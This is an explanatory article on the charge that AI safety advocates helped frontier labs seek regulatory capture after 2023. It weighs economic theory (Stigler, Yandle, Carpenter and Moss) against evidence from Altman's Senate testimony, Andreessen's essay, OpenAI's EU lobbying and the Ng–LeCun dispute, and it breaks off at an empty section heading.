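# Regulatory-capture accusations against AI safety advocates after 2023

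## What the accusation claims and how it can be tested

Since 2023, investors, researchers and government officials have accused artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates of helping the largest AI companies shut out competitors. They call this regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. AI safety advocates press for policy against catastrophic AI risk. Some work at non-profit groups and universities, and others at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The disputed proposals include licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models, as well as compulsory audits and duties to shut down dangerous systems. The accusers argue that such rules would give the labs a moat, or lasting barrier against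 rivals.

Most versions of the charge borrow an image from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers", which the investor Marc Andreessen applied to AI in a 2023 essay. The accusers have interests of their own. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questioned the sincerity of some talk about capture, particularly where companies made accusations that seemed self-serving.

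### Why a firm might want regulation

The theory behind the accusation goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, fixed prices, help against substitute products, or control over the entry of new rivals. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because cash subsidies would attract new firms. For example, the American quota on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that every new refinery could have claimed a share of it.

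One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Another came from Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler explained such results by the effort it takes to follow policy. A voter who loses a few dollars to a quota has little reason to study it, while the industry that gains from it has good reason to pay for campaigns and persuasion.

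Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers treat it as the founding text on the subject. ProMarket's fifty-year retrospective judged that Stigler's most famous line, that regulation is as a rule acquired by the industry, is overstated. Stigler acknowledged that some regulations are onerous, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but regarded them as exceptional.

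### Baptists and bootleggers

Stigler explained why a firm would want a rule, and Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, explained how such a rule could win public support. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) was laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because the closure removes their legal competition for a day. Both groups gain, and regulators are content with a law that is easy to administer.

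Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) explains why the coalition achieves more than either group could alone. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, which the bootleggers could hardly offer themselves. They also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers supply money for politics out of the profits they expect. A politician who backs the law can then appeal to shared values and still pay for the next election. The two groups want slightly different things, since Baptists might accept a ban on Sunday drinking, while bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales by other people. Yandle therefore looked for the bootlegger's influence more in a rule's details than in its broad aim.

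One of his cases was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers to clean its exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did interests tied to dirtier eastern coal. Another was the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. Restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers but only 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's earnings for one quarter rose 81% to $86.6 million.

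The Baptists in this account can be sincere, and they need not even know that the bootleggers exist. The account also leaves open whether Sunday drinking does harm. People who apply it to AI often add, without arguing for it, that safety advocates are insincere, that the risks they warn about aren't real, or both.

### The four claims

The accusation against AI safety advocates usually runs together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

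| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive claim:** those who warn do not believe the warning, or voice it for gain | Private statements that contradict the public warning; a warning that begins when the speaker acquires something to sell | The same warning from the same person before any stake existed, or at real cost to that person |
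| **Benefit claim:** the proposed rule would favour established labs over their rivals | Costs that weigh more on rivals; duties that only a rival's way of doing business makes hard to meet | Exemptions that cover the rivals; duties that bind the established labs almost alone |
| **Lobbying claim:** those labs in fact worked to get that rule | Letters, testimony, draft text, lobbying records or money in favour of the specific provision | Opposition to the provision, or successful efforts to weaken it |
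| **Outcome claim:** the rules adopted did protect those labs | A law in force, followed by fewer entrants or a loss of ground by rivals that the law helps to explain | No law, or a law under which rivals continue to enter and grow |

The motive claim is the hardest to settle, because outsiders rarely know what a speaker privately believes. The lobbying claim can be checked against more records, but public positions can mislead. Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were often much less supportive in private. A critic could fairly call that hypocrisy, but it would still count against the lobbying claim, since a company that quietly resists a rule is not using the rule to keep out competitors.

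It is also unclear how often technology companies behave as Stigler predicted. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a centralised AI regulator, yet concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The paper predicts pressure from many other groups threatened by AI, including lawyers, educators and the health-care industry. The technology industry's record is a reason for some initial doubt about the lobbying claim, though a particular lab could be an exception.

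### Standards of proof

People allege regulatory capture much more often than they demonstrate it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) tried to raise the standard of evidence. It defines capture as a process in which rules, as written or as applied, repeatedly come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser should first give an account of the public interest that opponents could in principle show to be wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

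By this standard, the benefit claim is very weak evidence on its own. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's observation that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. A firm may gain by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Motive is no stronger as evidence, a point they illustrate with a character in a P. D. James novel who says that "every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive."

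Carpenter and Moss's test also concerns a different intent from the one in the motive claim. They ask whether an industry meant to shape a rule in its own favor. A lab executive could mean to do that while fully believing a warning about AI, and another could exaggerate the danger without seeking any rule.

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer expected this. The same caution applies to remarks by AI executives about the advantages of regulation.

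New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", since people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss themselves name the Civil Aeronautics Board as the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find evidence of industry action elusive. If Stigler's own prime example barely meets the standard, few accusations about AI will. It seems more useful to ask which of the four claims the evidence supports in a given case than to demand a single verdict on whether capture occurred.

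The same book makes two further distinctions that matter for AI. Capture can create rules, but it can also weaken or remove them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In one of their examples, federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s used preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, to keep state mortgage laws from applying to national banks. A company that fights AI regulation can therefore be suspected of capture as much as one that asks for it. Capture also comes in degrees. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter call it weak when special interests have made a rule worse than it could have been but the public still gains on balance, and strong when the rule does net harm. Only strong capture makes a case for scrapping the rule, and they suspect it is far less common than weak capture.

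### Sincere warnings that pay and self-serving rules that work

The four claims can be true or false in almost any combination. Drug approval rules, for example, are useful but favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that proving a drug safe and effective is expensive, and that established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman made a similar observation about the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer and led many smaller ones to leave the market. In both cases, the benefit claim can be true even if the rule does what its supporters promised.

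DuPont's motive for supporting the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, is disputed. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted controls for more than a decade. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont stood to gain because CFCs were a cheap commodity that many firms could produce, whereas the substitutes were more expensive and required research that a large chemical company could best afford.

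James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasised this commercial advantage in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Others give more weight to the science. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling US senators that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts. The company reversed its position only after an international panel of scientists reported measured ozone losses later that month, which is odd conduct for a firm with a settled plan to profit from a ban. DuPont may also have preferred a treaty because it feared American rules that would bind it but not foreign producers. It could have had all of these motives at once.

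Whichever account is right, DuPont's prospects had no bearing on whether CFCs destroyed ozone, and the case for the phase-out rested on evidence that scientists outside the company could check. The equivalent question for AI is whether a lab's warning has grounds that do not depend on trusting the lab.

### A worked example: the cost of an audit

If a law required every AI developer to pay for an annual safety audit costing $10 million regardless of the developer's size, a firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on the audit, while a firm with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. The burden as a share of revenue would be a thousand times heavier for the small firm, so the benefit claim looks strong.

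If legislators exempt every firm with revenue below $500 million, the $50 million firm pays nothing to comply and gains a small advantage over the giant. The $500 million figure is a coverage threshold, the level of revenue, computing power or training cost above which a rule applies. Such concessions are common, and Stigler expected them because small firms have political strength out of proportion to their output. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%.

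The exemption moves the problem to the firms just above the line. A developer with $501 million in revenue pays about 2% of its revenue for the audit, a hundred times the giant's share. A firm that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit before the audit earns $99.8 million on revenue of $499 million, but once the audit applies, it needs about $549 million in revenue to earn the same profit. Some firms would hold back their growth or sell themselves to a larger company. A charge that rose gradually with revenue would remove most of this effect.

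Whether any of this protects a frontier lab depends on its rivals. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers to entry does not apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $10 million audit would add 1% to the cost of such a run. That would hardly stop a company that could raise $1 billion, but the audit could be a large expense for a company that builds smaller models for a particular industry, if the law covers such models.

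### Why a duty to recall models is different

Many developers release open weights, meaning they publish a model's trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and no one can recall it. A duty to shut down a dangerous model on demand therefore affects these developers in a way that calculations of audit costs leave out.

A lab that keeps its weights private runs the model on servers it controls, so it can shut the model down by no longer serving it. A developer that publishes the weights can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it cannot shut down the copies that other people have already downloaded, some of them since modified. If the law requires developers to be able to shut down every copy, a developer that publishes its weights cannot comply however much it spends, and the only safe course is not to publish them.

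A company with $50 billion in revenue can no more recall weights it has published than a start-up can. A revenue exemption would help the start-up but not the large company. A recall duty therefore favors developers of any size that sell access to private models, so the benefit claim can hold for a recall duty even where an exemption has defeated it for an audit.

Legislators can avoid the problem by limiting the recall duty to copies the developer controls. The law then offers no protection against copies outside the developer's control, which may be the ones that worried people in the first place. The release of open weights cannot be undone, which makes a full recall duty unworkable for them and is also why safety advocates worry about releasing dangerous models. Evidence that the duty favours closed labs does not show whether that worry is justified.

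### Studies of influence on AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists general reasons to expect trouble with capture in AI, including rapid technical change, a knowledge gap between industry and regulators, and a high concentration of resources. Officials who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant companies for advice, and those companies have a stake in the answer. These conditions don't indicate whether the companies will use their influence to obtain stricter or looser rules.

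Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts related questions in January and February 2024, before most of the disputes over AI legislation had ended. They held 17 interviews: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with members of US civil society groups, and four with people at European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees most often named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence (15 of 17 interviews), followed by advocacy such as private meetings and dinners (13), influence over academic research (10), information management (9), and the status of industry figures and influence over the media (7 each).

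Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed whether companies were using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it. One doubter was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other, a think-tank executive, thought developers were not yet trying to keep out competitors because they still had to commercialise their products, a reason that no longer holds. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at that point. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers showed each person a table of possible channels, which may have raised the counts. RAND, the research organisation where the lead author was a fellow, funded the work with gifts from its supporters.

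A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), reached a more alarmed conclusion. The team, led from Trinity College Dublin, sorted 27 mechanisms of corporate capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 of which they had collected themselves and 75 of which came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances and urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

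The count measures how often reporters described certain conduct, not how often industry succeeded, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to quantify the extent of capture. Some of the mechanisms, such as lobbying and political donations, are ordinary and often lawful, and would meet only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters sample. Before discussion, each article's two readers had chosen identical sets of mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35.

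The study is more informative about the direction of industry pressure. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument justifying industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). None of the 11 recurring arguments called for stricter rules. The taxonomy's nearest match to the charge against safety advocates is "ethics washing", in which companies pose as guardians of safety without taking meaningful action. Ethics washing would be relevant to a company's sincerity, but it does not involve seeking a rule that rivals cannot meet.

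## Altman's licensing proposal and Andreessen's essay, 2023

The accusation took its lasting form within three weeks in May and June 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. On 30 May, he and the heads of two rival labs signed a warning about human extinction. In his essay of 6 June, Andreessen described such warnings as cover for companies that wanted a cartel.

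### What Altman asked for

Altman testified about six months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. He told the senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also asked for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape.

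The effect on competition would depend largely on which models needed a licence. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, which could be raised or lowered as algorithms improved, but he gave no figure. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour or to help create novel biological agents, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of that time.

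Altman said several times that he did not want to burden small firms. He thought the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that the rules should leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. He warned that regulation could impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

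His written answers to the senators, dated 22 June, were similar. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He said that how to define such models and how to protect smaller firms from unnecessary regulation were open questions.

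All this weakens the simplest benefit claim, that licensing crushes start-ups, but doesn't refute it. A threshold based on computing power exempts anyone who cannot afford a very large training run, but the capability threshold Altman preferred would cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Altman also suggested in writing that licensees might have to adopt state-of-the-art security, and he did not tell the senators whether licensees could publish their models' weights. If they could not, the rule would have stopped even a very rich company from releasing open weights at the frontier.

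Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models in any case. He saw dangers in that but also a benefit, since there would be fewer companies to watch closely. A critic could fairly reply that having so few companies would suit both a leading lab and its regulator.

### Objections at the hearing

Senators and another witness raised the problem of capture the same day. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported a new agency but warned of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, also worried that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger". The large technology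 companies did not all agree with Altman. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

The hearing also produced some evidence on the motive claim. Blumenthal quoted a warning from Altman's blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman wrote it in early 2015, months before OpenAI launched that December and before it had anything to sell, although he may already have been thinking about starting a lab. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. That makes a purely financial motive less likely, but running an important company also brings influence and standing. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, said his sincerity was physically apparent, but that is weak evidence.

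### The extinction statement

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it (Goudarzi, 2023).

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) prominently named the chief executives of three labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Senior people from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no leaders of Meta did. The academics who signed included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun worked at Meta and did not sign, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

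Of the first 50 signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, 20 worked at companies that build AI, including one who also held a university post. Another 22 listed only a university or research institute as their affiliation, among them scholars of climate and law and several scientists in China. The remaining eight included a congressman, a Taiwanese minister and Bill Gates.

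Signatories with university posts could still own shares or earn consulting fees, but it is difficult to see what a climate scientist would gain from protecting OpenAI against competition. One of the company signatories was Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which had built its business on publishing the weights of its image models and would have had reason to fear strict licensing.

The statement also proposed no agency, threshold, licence or other rule, so taken alone it supports neither the benefit claim nor the lobbying claim. It mattered to the accusation because of its timing. Altman had just asked Congress to license his industry and was now warning of extinction, so it was easy to treat the warning as a sales pitch for the licence.

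### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen made that connection in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which he published on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He argued that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that AI was the latest example. He acknowledged that new technologies can do harm and that a panic may grow out of a legitimate concern, but he objected that panic inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. Even if he was right about the pattern, no one can use it to determine which concerns are legitimate.

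Andreessen then sorted the people demanding AI rules into Yandle's two groups. He was harsher about both than Yandle had been, calling the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators". He saw AI's bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money behind regulatory barriers. He wrote that bootleggers win, and he expected them to get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" even if the Baptists were sincere and right.

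Andreessen also argued that apparent Baptists were probably bootleggers if a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet paid them to "foster AI panic." This extended the accusation to people who had no AI company to protect.

Andreessen conceded that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments needed an answer on their merits. On extinction, he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that because evolution has not primed it to fight for survival, it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He added that believers in the danger offered no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would recognise a danger zone. In the same passage, however, he returned to motives, which he said he would not normally do. He suggested that AI developers who warn about their own work are claiming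 credit for its importance, that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that concern about AI risk had become a cult.

Andreessen accepted one of the five risks he discussed, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI.

Andreessen had a clear interest in the outcome because his firm invests in AI start-ups. He closed the essay by saying that he and the firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. Rules that made it harder for new companies to catch up with OpenAI would have reduced the value of such investments. A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the host said he was wary of venture capitalists because they tend to talk up their own investments. Andreessen joked that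 other guests were presumably "pure as the driven snow", and said that as a regulated investment adviser he tried not to bring up specific companies. That may prevent him from promoting a particular holding, but he still has a general interest in light regulation.

### The Dodd-Frank comparison

Andreessen's main historical evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He wrote that reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but that the big banks co-opted the law and were much larger by 2023 than in 2008.

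The growth of the banks is weak evidence for this account. Some of it came from rescues before the law existed, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008. The law's heaviest duties, such as regular stress tests and plans for an orderly failure, fell on the largest banks, and the industry fought many of its provisions. Peltzman's observation that the reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market gives Andreessen more support. It suggests that large banks benefited from the law, but it does not show that they had sought the law for that purpose. The number of American banks had also been falling since the 1980s.

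Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board seems a closer precedent for Andreessen's worry than Dodd-Frank, and a more alarming one. Dodd-Frank mostly added duties for banks already in business, whereas the board controlled entry to the airline industry, as Altman's licence would control entry to frontier AI development. However, an airline had to show that the public needed its service, which established airlines could easily dispute, while an AI developer would have to show that its model passed safety tests. How far a licence protected the leading labs would depend on who wrote the tests and whether a newcomer could pass them.

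### Whether a salary shows a motive

Andreessen stretches the word "bootlegger" well beyond Yandle's meaning. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, but a salaried safety researcher gains nothing when a licensing agency turns away a rival of OpenAI, unless the researcher works for a lab or owns a share of one.

I think most people would accept a more modest version of Andreessen's point, which is that someone whose job depends on donors' fear of AI has a reason not to conclude that the fear is misplaced. They would accept the same about any other profession. Readers should check such a person's work with that in mind. But we can't tell from a salary whether a researcher worries because of the job or took the job because of the worry. Judging people by who pays them would also discredit Andreessen and every lab employee who says that AI is safe.

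Andreessen's remark about executives who warn of AI while building it is harder to dismiss. Such an executive may sincerely believe that someone will build the technology anyway and that a careful lab should get there first, but this belief is also very convenient for them.

### Patel's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen a few months earlier, answered the essay in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. Patel agreed with much of it, including that people overstated the dangers of misinformation and inequality, that naive attempts to regulate AI would probably do more harm than good, and that it would be very bad for China to overtake the United States.

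He objected that Andreessen had not engaged with the worry that developers may fail to control AI systems as those systems reach and then exceed human ability. Andreessen had called people with this worry cultists, questioned their motives and lumped them in with people who wanted to police online speech. Saying that people build and control AI assumes the point in dispute.

Patel's position is useful because it separates two questions that Andreessen had joined, whether AI is dangerous and whether licensing is a good response. Patel shared much of the distrust of regulation but still took the danger seriously. If he was right, proof that licensing would create a cartel would be a good argument against licensing, but it would not solve the problem of controlling AI.

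### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

More direct evidence on the lobbying claim came on 20 June, when Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They concerned the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which was still in draft.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that the proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September 2022 the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed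 systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that could pass for human work. The company also asked for exceptions in education and employment, for example when an AI system drafts a job description, and for freedom to make safety updates without a lengthy official assessment first.

OpenAI got much of what it had lobbied for. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment, or the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It placed fewer duties on the makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, and OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. Perrigo's report does not establish how much of the change was due to OpenAI, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. The Parliament's text still had to go through a final round of negotiations.

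OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed to make those measures a legal minimum. At the Senate hearing, Blumenthal had said that many industries favour rules in general but dislike every specific rule, though he thought then that the AI companies might be different.

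The documents show that OpenAI sought lighter rules in Europe and tried to avoid high-risk status, which would have imposed heavy fixed costs on anyone who built a general-purpose model. This counts against the usual form of the accusation, because a company seeking protection from competitors might have welcomed those costs.

The Brussels paper and the Senate testimony are consistent with a company seeking different rules in different places and at different times. The paper came eight months before the hearing and before the release of ChatGPT, so OpenAI's views may have changed. But Altman was still critical of the Act in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. The European rules would have applied to products that OpenAI was already selling, while the American licence would have applied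 to models that did not yet exist. One can defend that combination on safety grounds, since future models may be more dangerous, but it would also have put off most of the cost of compliance.

The documents do support a different suspicion, that large AI developers sought lighter rules for themselves. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, and OpenAI argued along similar lines. Perrigo pointed out that the companies building general-purpose systems are often larger than those applying them. Lighter duties for the builders could therefore have moved costs onto smaller customers. That would be closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens rules, than to a scheme for using strict rules to shut out rivals.

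### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

Altman next testified before Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted a marked change in posture since 2023, with Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave all urging senators to take a hands-off approach. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system of prior approval for AI, Altman said it would be disastrous. A licence is a form of prior approval, so he had rejected the central idea of his 2023 testimony.

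Altman's reversal makes it less likely that licensing was part of a settled plan to keep out competitors, because OpenAI had more strong rivals in 2025 than in 2023 and so more to gain from a barrier. He may never have expected Congress to act and seen little risk in endorsing a licence that no one was about to require, or he may have changed his position to suit a new administration that opposed such rules. Both explanations would reflect badly on his candour without showing that OpenAI had worked to get the rule. Congress had not created a licensing agency by the time he gave up the idea.

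## Ng and LeCun against Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis, 2023

In late October 2023, two prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, made charges similar to Andreessen's. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, and had taught Altman at Stanford. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, whom he was now criticising. Because both men understood the technology as well as the people issuing the warnings, their charges carried more weight than those of Andreessen, an investor.

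Governments were then making some of their first decisions about the most capable models. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Two days later, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. Ng and LeCun supported each other publicly, but they accused different people of different things.

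### Ng's accusation

Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. Business Insider reported that he called that fear a weapon for lobbyists who wanted laws that would damage open-source developers, by which he meant mainly those who release open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quoted him as calling licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation.

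Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out that Ng did not name any company. Altman, however, had asked for licensing in May. Several news reports said Ng had accused Big Tech of lying. The remarks they quoted do not contain that word, but a company that creates fear to avoid competition would be dishonest. Ng was making a claim about companies' motives as well as their lobbying.

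Ng was milder in his own writing. In his Halloween letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. He wrote that others had a financial incentive to spread fear: individuals could earn speaking fees, non-profits could raise funds, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough. He had written in *Existential Risk?* in June that he really respected some of the scientists who signed the extinction statement.

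Ng repeated the charge to senators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, writing that large companies wanted licensing or burdensome reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He did not identify the companies or cite any letter, meeting or draft text, so his lobbying claim had little support beyond Altman's public statements.

In the same statement, Ng estimated the danger by multiplying three guesses about the next 100 years: a chance below 0.1% that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a chance below 1% that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it, and a chance below 1% that it gains the means to kill everyone. The product is one in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. Someone who put each step at 10% would get one in a thousand, ten thousand times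 higher. The steps may also be linked, since a system able to acquire such means would probably be good at evading other systems.

The estimate helps to explain the accusation, because anyone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten million will naturally look for another reason why an executive would warn of it.

### LeCun's accusation

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made his accusation on X on 29 October. He was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had in March organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Tegmark had written that arguments about extinction could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone."

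LeCun answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. In posts collected by DailyAI, he told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open AI research and development. Two days later he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research, code and models.

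This makes the academics the equivalent of Yandle's Baptists, so LeCun's complaint could be right even if Hinton and Bengio believed everything they said. It would be wrong if nobody was lobbying for such a ban, or if the academics' warnings did not affect the lobbying.

LeCun was less consistent about the executives. On 31 October he posted that at least one Big Tech company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". But in a comment quoted by VentureBeat, he said that "lying" was a big word he hadn't used, and that some of these leaders were "genuinely worried". He thought they were wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to consider AI safe in their own hands but not in the public's. He had dropped his claim about motives for at least some of the executives but kept his claim about lobbying. This made his position easier to defend, because he no longer had to show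 what his rivals privately believed.

LeCun had little evidence that the closed labs were seeking a ban on open research. Altman had told senators that the rules should leave room for open-source projects, and OpenAI had lobbied the EU for lighter obligations. But LeCun's fear had some basis. Strict licensing could have stopped the open release of frontier models' weights, and Hinton opposed such releases. He mocked the case for them by proposing to "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." That view suited the closed labs, whether or not they had asked anyone to express it.

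LeCun said rules on product deployment were fine, and necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. But he opposed rules on research and development, particularly limits on computing power.

Other critics thought the companies wanted to distract people. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said Big Tech was using a "quasi-religious ideology" to promote its products and strengthen its position. She and others argued that talk of hypothetical risks drew attention away from copyright theft and lost jobs. This is hard to reconcile with Ng's charge, since a company trying to distract regulators presumably wants fewer rules in the near future, while a company that wants licensing rules to keep out competitors needs new ones.

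### What Ng and LeCun stood to gain

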